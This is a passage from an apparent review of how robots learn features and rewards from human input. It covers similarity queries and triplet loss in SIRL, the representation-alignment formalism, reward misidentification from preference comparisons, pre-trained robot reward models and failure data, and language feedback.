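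The problem with label queries is that a random scene rarely shows the concept. If two objects are placed at random, for example, one is seldom above the other. For seven of the nine concepts, random scenes contained on average 8 positive examples for every 100 negative ones. A person arranging the scenes can make half of them positive, as the simulated demonstrations did. These demonstrations led to much better concepts than random label queries, except for "near" and "forward", where random scenes already contained plenty of positives.

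The robot can also find more positives by choosing its label queries well. Bobu and colleagues tried these rules:

- Random: generate any scene.
- Confusion: search for a scene to which the small network gives a value close to 0.5.
- Confrand: pick one of the two rules above at random for each question.
- Augment: take a scene that the person has already labeled with the rarer answer, and change it slightly. The robot can mix this with any of the other rules.

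Augment helped most when people had given few answers, because it quickly found more positive examples. No rule for choosing questions was best for every concept, but confrand was the most consistent. Random questions were good enough for "near" and "forward".

Demonstrations required fewer answers than chosen label queries but about twice as much time. An expert user could label 100 scenes in two minutes but needed ten minutes to arrange and label 100. With demonstrations and feature queries, the larger network reached 80 percent accuracy after about 200 answers, or 20 minutes at that speed. With chosen label queries and feature queries, it took about 500 answers on most concepts, which would take ten minutes.

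These times are the only human measurement in the comparison, since a program gave all the answers. The researchers report the main results for a single random seed. When they flipped some of the labels at random, the small network still worked with error rates of 1 to 10 percent but did much worse at 25 percent. They acknowledge that people may not make mistakes at random. A person who is asked whether a cup is upright will hesitate mostly when it leans a little, and the confusion rule will pick many such cups once the small network is nearly right. Like volume removal, the rule can therefore favor questions that are hard to answer.

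Finally, the researchers tested the concepts on a real robot arm with a depth camera. A user chose a concept and two objects, and the robot worked out where to put one of them. It found good poses for objects it had never seen, but the object it placed sometimes collided with the other one because the concepts don't cover collisions. The researchers don't give a success rate.

### Which two are most alike?

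A person can teach "upright" in this way only if they already know that the robot is missing that feature. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to learn people's features without asking anyone to list them, so in *SIRL* they used similarity queries, in which the person picks the two most similar of three trajectories.

Suppose the person sees three paths: one carries the mug level around the left side of the laptop, one carries it level around the right side, and one stays close to the first path but with the mug tipped over. The first and third paths are probably the closest pair in raw coordinates, but a person thinking about spills on the laptop would pick the first two as most similar. From that answer, the robot can learn that the side doesn't matter much and that something about the third path does, even though nobody has mentioned tilt.

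Each query uses three trajectories because it is hard to say whether two are similar without a threshold for similarity, and people are better at relative judgments. A query has three possible answers, so it can provide at most log₂ 3 bits of information, about 1.58, compared with 1 bit for a preference query.

### From answers to distances

The robot trains a network φ that turns a whole trajectory ξ into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Six numbers were enough in the simulations. The distance between two trajectories is the squared distance between their embeddings:

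$$d(\xi_1,\xi_2)=\|\phi(\xi_1)-\phi(\xi_2)\|^2$$

Call the pair that the person picked P₁ and P₂, and the odd one out N. If the embedding agrees with the person, P₁ and P₂ are closer to each other than either is to N:

$$d(P_1,P_2)<d(P_1,N)\qquad\text{and}\qquad d(P_1,P_2)<d(P_2,N)$$

A network could come very close to satisfying both by giving every trajectory almost the same embedding. To prevent this, we require the odd one out to be farther away by at least a margin α:

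$$d(P_1,P_2)-d(P_1,N)+\alpha\le 0$$

If the left side is above zero, its value measures how badly the embedding breaks the condition. If it is zero or below, there is nothing to correct. Replacing negative values with zero gives the triplet loss, here for an anchor A, a trajectory P that should be near it and a trajectory N that should be far away:

$$L_{trip}(A,P,N)=\max\left(d(A,P)-d(A,N)+\alpha,\ 0\right)$$

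In many uses of this loss, one item is the reference and the other two are compared with it. A similarity query has no reference, and P₁ and P₂ play the same part in the answer. The symmetric loss therefore uses each of them as the anchor once:

$$L_{sim}=L_{trip}(P_1,P_2,N)+L_{trip}(P_2,P_1,N)$$

The robot adds up this loss over all the answers and adjusts the network to reduce the total. If every trajectory had the same embedding, each answer would still contribute 2α.

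For example, suppose the embeddings are points in a plane, with P₁ at (0, 0), P₂ at (2, 0), N at (3, 1) and a margin of 1. The squared distances are 4 between P₁ and P₂, 10 between P₁ and N, and 2 between P₂ and N. With P₁ as the anchor, 4 − 10 + 1 is negative, so the loss is zero. With P₂ as the anchor, the loss is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. P₂ is closer to N, the odd one out, than to its partner P₁, and a loss that used only P₁ as the anchor would not penalize this.

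The gradient of the second term pulls P₁ and P₂ toward each other and pushes P₂ and N away from each other. The table shows the effect of one step of size 0.1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| P₂ | (2, 0) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| N | (3, 1) | (3.2, 1.2) |
| Squared distance, P₁ to P₂ | 4 | 1.04 |
| Squared distance, P₁ to N | 10 | 9.28 |
| Squared distance, P₂ to N | 2 | 5.2 |
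| Loss | 3 | 0 |

Training changes the network's weights instead of moving the points directly, so the embeddings of other trajectories change as well. This lets the robot learn about trajectories that nobody has judged.

The loss depends only on distances, so rotating all the embeddings together wouldn't change it. So no single number in the embedding has to correspond to tilt, and the robot can't show the person a list of what it has learned. It can still learn a reward by asking ordinary preference queries and using the Bradley-Terry formula to train another small network that maps the embedding to a reward.

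### Similarity and the preference of the day

A person's preference can change with the situation while the features stay the same. Bobu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a full mug kept away from their laptop. On another day, when the mug holds only an espresso, they want it close to the laptop to keep the rest of the table clear. Their answers to many preference queries would flip, but two paths over the laptop would still be alike in that respect.

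Preference queries also provide little information about a feature the person doesn't care about. Someone who is indifferent to tilt chooses between a level cup and a tilted one at random. Training a network on those choices doesn't teach it to represent tilt, so the robot may have to learn tilt again if it matters in the next task. If the person instead judges similarity by everything that could matter to them across tasks, their answers should teach the robot about tilt even when they don't currently care about it.

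But a person can't always judge similarity without considering which features matter more. For example, the earlier table includes three paths, described here by closeness to the laptop and then tilt: wide and level (0, 0), wide and tilted (0, 2), and over the laptop and tilted (2, 2). The squared distance from the second path to each of the others is 4. To choose the more similar pair, the person has to decide whether tilt matters more than closeness to the laptop. Someone worried about the laptop would probably pair the two wide paths, and someone worried about spills would pair the two tilted ones. A person's current preference can therefore influence the answer whenever several features change at once.

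### Two tests of a representation

The simulated experiments measured two things. Feature prediction error shows how easily the true features can be recovered from the embedding. The researchers freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change, and fit a linear formula that predicts the true features φ\* from the embedding:

$$\hat\phi(\xi)=W\phi(\xi)+b$$

They fit W and b on 80 percent of a set of trajectories. The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true features on the other 20 percent. This test suits an embedding that can be rotated freely, because a linear formula can undo the rotation.

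Test preference accuracy measures whether the embedding helps the robot learn what someone wants. The researchers draw 20 rewards at random, each a different weighted sum of the true features. For each reward, the robot learns from a set of answered preference queries and then predicts the answers to others. The accuracy is the share of correct predictions, averaged over the 20 rewards.

### Simulations with a grid and an arm

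The simpler of two simulated environments was a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles. Each trajectory was a path of nine states between opposite corners, described by 19 numbers in all. The features were the distances to the three objects and the angle of the robot's hand at the end. In the second environment, a seven-joint arm moved over a table near a laptop and a person. Each trajectory had 21 states of 97 numbers, or 2,037 numbers in all. The features were the arm's height above the table, the tilt of its hand, and its closeness to the laptop and to the person. In both environments, the simulated human picked the two trajectories whose true features were closest to each other.

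Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with four other ways of getting an embedding:

- A variational autoencoder compresses trajectories and learns to reconstruct them, without any human input.
- Multi-task preference learning trains one shared embedding on the preferences of either 10 or 50 simulated people.
- Single-preference learning uses the answers of one idealized person who weighs all features equally.
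- The random embedding is a network whose weights have their random starting values.

SIRL and the methods that learned from preferences each received the same number of answers to train the embedding, between 100 and 1,000. The robot then used 10 to 190 more preference queries to learn each test reward. During that stage, SIRL's embedding stayed frozen while the others kept changing, because each method worked best that way. The random embedding therefore shows how well the robot learns from preferences without earlier training.

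In the grid, SIRL's embeddings predicted the true features better than all the others, and 100 answers were enough for them to produce more accurate rewards. With the arm, SIRL gave no advantage in learning rewards at 100 answers. On its own it did no better than chance, and when the network had first been trained as an autoencoder, it did only as well as the autoencoder. Freezing the embedding probably made this worse, since the answers to preference queries couldn't repair a poor one. SIRL began to outperform the others at 500 answers and beat all of them at 1,000.

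Starting from an autoencoder helped SIRL in the grid but hurt it with the arm. The arm's 2,037 numbers are strongly correlated, and an autoencoder has to reconstruct all of them, including many that people would ignore.

The random embedding often did better than embeddings trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that this is because a network trained on a few people's preferences may learn to rely on things that only happened to go along with those preferences. A random network keeps some of the information in a trajectory, and the robot can still adjust its weights later. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023), a study of robot swarms, found something similar. An untrained network agreed with human labels on 69 percent of triplets in one swarm model and 61 percent in another, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

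Using more people didn't reliably help either. When 50 simulated people share 1,000 answers, each gives only 20, which may be too few to learn what any of them wants. In the grid, the embedding trained on 50 people's preferences predicted the true features worse than a random embedding did. The embedding from 10 people was the best of those trained on preferences. Someone using multi-task preference learning would have to find the right number of people by trial and error. Similarity answers can be pooled without this problem, as long as people judge similarity in roughly the same way.

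### Ten people and two features

For the user study, the researchers recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 on a university campus, most of them with a technical background. They used the simulated arm but removed the person from the scene, leaving two features: height above the table and closeness to the laptop. Participants could rotate the view and replay each motion, and the program drew its path.

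The researchers first explained the two features and gave examples of preferences someone might have. Each participant then answered 100 similarity queries. Next, each received a scenario and answered 100 preference queries with it in mind. In one scenario, there was smoke in the kitchen and the mug was empty, so the arm should stay high and close to the laptop.

The robot trained one SIRL embedding on all ten people's similarity answers. For each person, it then learned a reward from 70 of their preference answers and predicted the other 30. The researchers repeated this with 50 different splits of the answers and compared the embedding with a random one.

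| What the researchers compared | Result for SIRL against the random embedding | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the two true features | About twice as predictive | < 0.0001 |
| Prediction of a person's own preferences | Better | 0.0246 |
| The same, leaving that person's similarity answers out | Better | 0.0427 |
| Prediction of simulated preferences | Better | < 0.001 |

For the third row, the robot trained the embedding on nine people's answers and tested it on the tenth person. The result was almost the same as when the tenth person had contributed, so someone new could benefit from similarity questions that others have answered. However, all ten had heard the same explanation of the same two features, which may have made their judgments more alike than they would be at home. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" what participants paid attention to.

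The improvement in predicting preferences was much smaller than in the simulations. Noise in people's preference answers may explain part of this, since both embeddings did slightly better when a program answered the preference queries. The similarity answers were probably noisy too. Some participants said the flat screen was misleading and two motions could look similar from one angle and different from another. Some struggled to weigh the two features against each other when both changed. SIRL also did slightly better for the six people whose scenarios involved both features, which may mean the embedding had mixed height and closeness, making a reward that depends on only one of them harder to learn.

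The study's only baseline was the random embedding, which the researchers chose because it was the best realistic competitor in their simulations. Nobody knows whether the methods would rank the same way with real answers. The study also doesn't show how similarity queries compare with feature traces or demonstrations when people provide them.

It also doesn't compare the two kinds of question at equal effort. With the random embedding, the robot used 70 answers from each person. With SIRL, it used those 70 plus 100 answers about similarity from each person. Asking 100 more preference queries instead might have helped more. The test on the tenth person avoids this problem for that person, who gave 70 answers under either method. But the other nine had answered 900 similarity questions between them, so the approach makes most sense when many people or many tasks will use the same embedding.

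The program drew all the similarity queries at random, so any gain in the study comes from the kind of question. A robot that chose its questions well might need fewer of them. Bobu and colleagues proposed choosing queries as future work, including using the current embedding to ask about particular features as the robot learns.

### Getting more from fewer similarity questions

Answering hundreds of similarity questions is tedious, and later researchers found several ways to reduce the work. In the swarm study mentioned above, people looked at a picture of the robots' paths and assigned the behavior to a class, such as milling or dispersal, or to a new one. The program then built triplets from two behaviors in one class and one in another. Sorting 30 behaviors into three classes of ten gives 2,700 triplets, because each of the 135 pairs within classes can be combined with any of the 20 behaviors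 outside its class. Showing the same 30 behaviors in separate groups of three would give only ten triplets.

Human labels and a filter that removed uninteresting behaviors together raised the share of correctly judged triplets from 86.5 to 88.1 percent in one swarm model and from 72.1 to 74.3 percent in the other. The study doesn't separate their effects, so the labels may account for only part of the gain. Classes also suit swarm behaviors better than paths for carrying a mug over a table, because a path's distance from the laptop varies continuously and people would have to decide where one class ends.

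Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, asked both which two behaviors in each triplet are most similar and which two are most different. This ranks the three pairs by similarity, so there are six possible answers, and each gives up to 2.58 bits of information. They wanted to find varied ways for simulated robots to walk, so that a damaged robot would have alternatives. A program answered all 25,000 triplets, which is more than a person realistically could, so the results don't show how the method would work with fewer answers.

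In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) objected to asking people to sort motions into similar and different ones, because it is a chore they have to finish before they can customize their robot. In their study, 25 people designed signals for a small wheeled robot that looks for lost items. They browsed videos, sounds and head movements and tried out some of them. The program treated the options a person tried as similar to each other and different from the ones they ignored. It trained on sets of three, two options from one group and one from the other, using the same symmetric loss as SIRL.

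Watching someone try 5 of 100 options produces 23,275 triplets without asking any questions. But most of these triplets pair two ignored options, which the person may have skipped for different reasons, so they are far less reliable than direct answers. What someone tries also depends on what they currently want, though combining data from many people should reduce that problem because their wishes differ. In a test with 42 other people, the resulting features were better for learning preferences than features learned without human data. This comparison doesn't show that watching people browse works better than asking them about similarity.

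A robot can also change which triplets it asks about. The closest test of this is in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which looks for large collections of good but varied solutions. Its program first asks about random solutions, which are often poor. As the search finds better ones, the program asks about those, retrains its measure of similarity and continues. The paper compares this with a version that asks only about random solutions before the search begins. In one task, the program had to find different positions that a simulated arm could reach.

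| Task | Asked once, about random solutions | Asked during the search | True measure known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm positions | 54.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Maze | 35.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |

The scores combine the quality and variety of all the solutions found during the search, and higher is better. Asking questions during the search scored nearly as well as using the true measure. Not all of the gain comes from better questions, because the search also used the improved measure as it went along. In the maze, the advantage disappeared when Ding and colleagues scored only the solutions kept at the end (22.5 against 23.7). A program answered the questions in both tasks, and the new triplets came from the current collection without any estimate of how informative each would be.

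It is unclear whether anyone has used information gain to choose which three trajectories a robot asks a person to compare. To calculate information gain, the robot would need the probability of each answer. The triplet loss doesn't give that probability, but Wang and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that does. The robot could train several embeddings and ask about a triplet for which they predict different answers.

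The rule would have to allow for questions that people find hard. Suppose the robot considers three embeddings equally likely: one with only closeness to the laptop, one with only tilt, and one with both. If people always answered according to their embedding, asking about the wide level path, the wide tilted path and the tilted path over the laptop would have an information gain of about 0.67 bits, because the first two embeddings predict different answers. But a person who pays equal attention to both features would have to guess, and the robot could take the guess as evidence that one feature doesn't matter. Letting people answer "can't tell" would help, as "about equal" did for preference queries.

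A robot might not need to ask questions if a model trained on other data already judges similarity as people do. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) tested this on alternatives a robot could offer to the goal a person wanted. SIRL ranked the person's preferred alternative as most similar 12 times, compared with 9 times each for a language model and for distances between pre-trained embeddings. The difference was clearest for complicated intentions such as serving wine. Unlike the other two methods, SIRL had the advantage of training on the person's own notion of similarity.

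## The dispute over explicit and passive learning of representations, 2022 to 2026

Feature traces and similarity queries take up a person's time before the robot has learned anything about what that person wants. Whether they are worth that time depends on what the robot could have learned without them. Some researchers want people to teach the representation directly, while others expect robots to learn most of it from large existing datasets.

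### The case for teaching the representation

In 2022, Bobu and Peng argued for human input aimed at the representation itself. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (2023), Bobu, Peng and colleagues formalized this as a problem and used that formulation to review over 100 papers. In their notation, φ_H is the representation a person uses to judge behavior, and φ_R is the one the robot uses to interpret the person's input.

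They set out four requirements, which they call desiderata:

- The representation captures everything that matters to the person, so that the robot can express their true reward.
- It leaves out irrelevant aspects, so that the robot can't build a reward on coincidences.
- People can teach it with little time and effort.
- People can understand it, which makes the robot safer and easier to correct.

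The best representation is the one with the highest alignment ψ:

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H)=-\min_F\sum_{s}\left\|F^\top\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\right\|^2-\lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

The sum runs over sequences of states s, which the robot observes as o_R and the person as o_H. F is a linear formula that translates the robot's representation into the person's, and the first term measures the error of the best translation. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each number in the robot's representation.

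The first term covers the first requirement, and the penalty per number covers the second. F has to be linear because of the third requirement. A neural network might recover the person's features from almost any representation, but training it could take a lot of labels. The formula doesn't include the fourth requirement, but Bobu and colleagues argue that meeting it takes almost no extra work, because a robot that can translate its representation can show people examples labeled with the translation.

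For the four paths in the mug example, and a person who thinks in terms of closeness to the laptop and tilt, the formula gives these values:

| Robot's representation | Translation error | Numbers to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness and tilt | 0 | 2 |
| Closeness, tilt and the mug's color | 0 | 3 |
| Closeness only | 6 | 1 |
| Twice the closeness plus the tilt | 4.3 | 1 |

The last row had a teaching risk of zero for someone with weights of −2 and −1, but it scores badly here because the formula requires the person's individual features, whatever the weights. That requirement makes sense if the weights will change, as they did for the person whose mug held only an espresso, but a robot with one fixed job could do it without learning each feature.

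The formula leaves out the time the person spent teaching. A representation that took ten hours to teach gets the same score as an identical one that took ten minutes, so we can't use the score to judge whether teaching features is worth the effort.

Bobu and colleagues use the four requirements to compare the main kinds of representation:

| Representation | Does it contain what the person cares about? | Where the effort goes | Can people understand it? |
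|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations, with end-to-end learning | Yes, mixed with everything else | Large amounts of varied task data | No |
| A list of features, designed or taught | Only if someone has supplied it | Building and extending the list | Yes |
| An embedding learned without human supervision | Perhaps | The designer's choice of training task | Perhaps the designer can |
| An embedding learned with human supervision | More likely | People's answers | Perhaps the designer can |
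| A graph of objects or subtasks and their relations | Only if someone has included it | Building and maintaining the graph | Yes |

FERL's traces extend a list of features, and SIRL's similarity answers supervise an embedding.

Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structure gives better alignment but always requires more human effort. They also expect that teaching the representation first should reduce the total effort, because a representation is smaller than a task and the robot can reuse it. Both can be true if the robot reuses the representation enough. As an invented example, suppose that giving 100 similarity answers saves a person 20 preference answers on every later task. The savings match the initial 100 answers after five tasks, but someone who only wants coffee delivered gives 80 more answers than they would have otherwise.

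### Which steps have evidence behind them

The paper defines its problem with a formula but proves no theorems, and Bobu and colleagues say they have no practical way to solve the problem. The nearest proof is Haug and colleagues' result about learners whose features can't express the true reward. That result supports the first requirement, but it doesn't show that the missing features should come from a person answering questions.

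The idea that people reduce a scene to a few relevant aspects comes from neuroscience and cognitive psychology. Extending it to how a robot should represent the scene is an analogy, and it has limits. Bobu and colleagues themselves discuss cases in which the robot has useful information that the person has missed.

They cite three measured comparisons. In the first, Tucker, Zhou and Shah found up to 60 percent better alignment with a supervised embedding than with raw observations. But that embedding was trained on ordinary task data and automatic training tasks, so the result is weak evidence about asking people for features. The other two are the FERL and SIRL experiments, where human supervision improved alignment unless the features were too noisy or the answers too few. Bobu co-wrote both of those papers, and the new paper replots their data without adding experiments. It doesn't report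 how much effort people put in for any of the three comparisons.

### When comparisons teach the wrong features

There is better evidence that task-specific input can teach the wrong reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a network on far more correct comparisons than any person would provide, then checked what it had learned.

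They used three simulated tasks: touching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. To get behavior of varying quality, they took a competent policy and replaced between 0 and 100 percent of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories, or 52,326 pairs, per task. A program labeled every pair according to the true reward. A neural network learned a reward from these labels, and the robot then practiced for a million steps to maximize it.

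| Task | New pairs the learned reward ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one on all three tasks (277 points to 124 on feeding), so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures.

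In nearly all the feeding trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so positions closer to the mouth were also farther back. The network learned to rank positions by how far back they were, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin because fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a simpler example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

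The ambiguity of the single mug demonstration recurs here at a much larger scale. Success on feeding rose from 6 percent with 780 comparisons to 44 percent with 7,140 and 60 percent with the full set, but success on scratching never exceeded about 1 percent.

Tien and colleagues then changed what the network received as input, which gives some idea of what feature questions could contribute:

- On the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds improved the robot's behavior drastically. A person could supply that information by answering feature queries about what matters. On feeding, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the network had misused a relevant one.
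- In a separate feeding test, hiding information about the food cut success from 97 to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot that trained on the true reward with the same information hidden still succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the gap hurt the learning of the reward and not the learning of the movement.
- A scratch requires touching the itch, moving a minimum distance from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network had all the measurements it needed to work this out, but it failed even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. When the researchers added a single input that indicated whether a scratch had happened, performance rose sharply.

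The scratching result is the best evidence in this dispute for explicit features, since a single concept achieved what tens of thousands of comparisons had not. But the researchers supplied a perfect version of that concept. In practice, a person would have to teach it, and the FERL experiments showed how much worse the results can be when novices do the teaching.

Features don't always make much difference. In a running task where the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward ranked the good policy above the bad one given enough data. FERL's advantage over demonstrations also nearly disappeared when only distance to the table mattered.

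Asking about newer behavior didn't solve the problem either. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the robot's latest policy, labeled the new pairs and continued training. After 50 rounds, the learned reward still predicted the labels well, but the robot still behaved badly. The researchers labeled every new pair instead of choosing informative ones, so the test doesn't show what a good selection rule would have achieved.

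### Learning from everyone else's data

Someone who doubts the need for feature teaching could reply that Tien and colleagues' data were plentiful but narrow, because all 52,326 comparisons came from 324 attempts at one task by one policy with varying amounts of noise. In data covering thousands of tasks, "farther back" and "closer to the mouth" would not always match, and the network would have to learn the difference.

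A supporter of passive learning could argue that most people want roughly the same things, since hardly anyone wants a robot to spill coffee on a laptop or hit them in the face with its elbow. If so, teaching these features separately in each kitchen is wasteful. Researchers could train one model on data from many robots and people, and each new user's robot would start with those features. Bobu and colleagues include low user effort among their four requirements, and a model that needs no input from the user meets that requirement best.

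The features people have taught so far are also simple. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for using features from a fixed list or learning them from simple inputs such as positions, because a real robot has to work from images. (Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping is a partial exception, since its final network works from point clouds.) The paper takes a middle position in the dispute by using ordinary preference answers to adjust the robot's visual representation.

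Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, made an early version of the case for existing data. Most work on reducing the number of comparisons had looked for better questions. They looked for more data from other tasks. Their network first learns from comparisons on N earlier tasks, with data D₁ to D_N, and looks for starting weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta,D_i),\ D_i\big)$$

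L is the prediction error under the Bradley-Terry formula. The expression inside the large brackets is the error that remains after one learning step of size α on task i. The result is a set of weights from which the network can quickly learn any of the earlier tasks, and probably a similar new one.

Hejna and Sadigh first trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, each in 25 variations with 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program labeled all 1.5 million comparisons. On six new tasks, the robot then needed about a twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE, a method without earlier training, had used. PEBBLE had needed 25,000 to learn to open a drawer. With the smaller number, Hejna and Sadigh's robot reached nearly 100 percent success on almost all the new tasks, while PEBBLE, given equally few, learned nothing useful.

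The new method chose its questions by how much three networks disagreed. This helped on some tasks, especially drawer opening, and made no difference on others, so most of the saving came from the earlier data. Hejna and Sadigh also claim that active selection hardly beats random questions in practice, but one of the two studies they cite is about answering questions about images. The experiments by Bıyık, Lindner and others are more relevant to robots, and their results are more mixed.

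Four people each gave 48 answers per method to train a simulated arm to reach a hidden goal, and all four got better results with the pre-trained network. The questions with the most disagreement often had options that looked identical to people, so Hejna and Sadigh let users skip questions and mixed in more random ones. All the users knew the field, and only one did the more complicated tasks.

Earlier training didn't always help. On a door-closing task, the pre-trained robot tried to grasp the handle first, while a robot trained with PEBBLE made progress by slamming its arm into the door. Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to work better for a task very different from the earlier ones.

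### Reward models for many robots

By 2026, researchers were training reward models meant for almost any robot and task. These models take a video and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and return a score. Most start from a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with four billion parameters and a collection of over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. For successful demonstrations, the model learns to predict progress, which rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This doesn't work for failures, where progress may go up and down and nobody has labeled it. Liang and colleagues therefore also train the model to say which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better. They create these comparisons without asking anyone,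 in three ways:

1. They pair a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores.
2. They pair videos of two different tasks and give the model the instruction for one of them.
3. They play part of a successful video backward, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

Robometer was tested in six new scenes at three institutions. Its rankings agreed with the correct ones 14 percent better on average than those of the best earlier models, and it was 32 percent better at telling successes from poorer attempts. Robots that used it to learn tasks or to filter their training data succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as robots that used the best alternative.

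*RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as general reward functions on successful and failed attempts by many robots. It also introduced a way to create training data by pairing existing videos with new instructions, so that a video of success at one task can serve as an example of failure at another. Models trained on this data did significantly better than off-the-shelf models of the same kinds.

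Some researchers have worked on both sides of this dispute. Bobu co-wrote Robometer, as did Bıyık, whose earlier work was on choosing good comparisons.

These results show that a robot can recognize progress on a new task in a new place without asking its user anything, but recognizing what a particular user wants is harder. In the mug example, the robot delivers the coffee whether it takes the wide path or the path over the laptop. If the collection includes both as successful demonstrations, both end with a progress of 1, and none of the three kinds of comparison would train Robometer to score one path higher than the other. The espresso drinker and the person with a full mug would also need opposite rewards for the same instruction.

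### The shortage of bad behavior

Like a single demonstration, a large collection rarely shows what people want to avoid. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that the main robot datasets consist mostly of successes. One exception, RoboMIND, includes about 5,000 failures labeled with their causes.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested what this does to reward models. They used real robot videos from RoboArena, where people score robots' attempts from 0 to 100, to check how often three models ranked pairs of attempts as people had. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. ReWind learns from successes and artificial failures. GVL uses a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score the video. Dopamine is a vision-language model trained further on task progress.

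| Task | Accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | Low to middle 0.6 range |
| Using tools | 0.52 to 0.62 |

The models tended to reward anything that looked like progress. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate while the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising. Telling a robot what to avoid is therefore not enough if its reward model can't detect violations.

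Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions of failures made no significant difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on the simplest tasks but didn't help with tool use. Adding a score for every moment of a failed attempt, to show when the score should fall, improved accuracy by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use.

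Nobody had scored the videos moment by moment, so the researchers had GVL produce ten sets of scores for a pair of attempts and kept as an example one that agreed with people about which attempt was better. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the improvement depended on human judgments about those tasks. This falls well short of a model that needs no human input on a new task. The researchers did not test Robometer, which includes many failures and uses some RoboArena scores.

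Tian and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents online. They reply that those examples rarely involve robots and don't include people's judgments of how bad the accidents were. Another is that the models lack touch and sound, but people judged the same videos correctly without either. A third is that a model could report when it is uncertain. They answer that a model with only good examples cannot learn how often it mistakes bad behavior for good.

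Failures on real robots are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect, so researchers who want this data mainly ask laboratories and companies to keep the failures they already have. Feature traces are another source, because people deliberately include bad states in them and the traces show which feature makes those states bad. A recording of a failed attempt shows only the whole event, and someone still has to judge it.

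### A comparison at equal effort

It is unclear whether anyone has compared explicit and passive learning on the same task with equal human effort. Hejna and Sadigh compared their method with one that had no earlier training, and Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with other reward models. Tien and colleagues gave their network useful features but didn't count the effort of teaching those features.

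A fair test could give each participant, say, 20 minutes with the same robot. Some would teach it features and then a reward, while others would spend the whole time answering comparisons to refine a pre-trained model. The test would have to cover preferences that most people share, such as keeping the cup upright, and unusual ones, such as keeping an espresso close to the laptop. Pre-training should do best on the shared preferences, and feature teaching has its best chance on the unusual ones.

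The researchers would also have to decide how to count the work of collecting the million trajectories. The participant does none of it, but somebody had to operate many of the robots. Spread over thousands of users, that work adds little per person, but for a single laboratory with an unusual robot it could exceed all the work of teaching. The work of teaching a representation can also be spread over many users if others can reuse it.

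## Telling and asking in words, 2023 to 2026

A person can say in a few seconds that they want their espresso close to the laptop. For a long time, a robot could do little with such a sentence because somebody had to connect its words to numbers the robot could calculate. Large language models made this easier. Given a description of the scene, they can match "laptop" to an object, infer that a person who worries about spills on a laptop probably also worries about spills on a phone, and write a function that measures the distance to both.

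A robot can query a person about a feature in words, as Cakmak and Thomaz's robot did in 2012, or the person can volunteer an instruction or a correction, which is not a query. In some newer systems, the robot asks a language model, rather than the person, which feature it is missing.

### Showing the person what would have worked

A robot that a factory has taught to fetch ceramic and metal mugs might crash when its new owner asks for a glass one. The owner sees the crash but can't tell whether the cause was the mug's material, its position or the table. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) had the robot look for a likely cause and then ask the owner about it.

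A pilot study first tested whether people could say, without help, which properties of the objects mattered for tasks on a simulated tabletop. None of the five participants did better than chance. Two listed too many properties because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. When the instruction was to put an object on the blue pan, for example, they chose the pan's color but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the target could be anything other than a pan. Feature queries are quick to answer, but these results suggest that a general question about what matters can get a poor answer.

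The full method works as follows:

1. The robot fails at a task, and the person demonstrates it once.
2. A program edits the image of the scene by changing colors or shapes or by removing objects, and runs the robot's policy on each edited version.
3. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as the person did.
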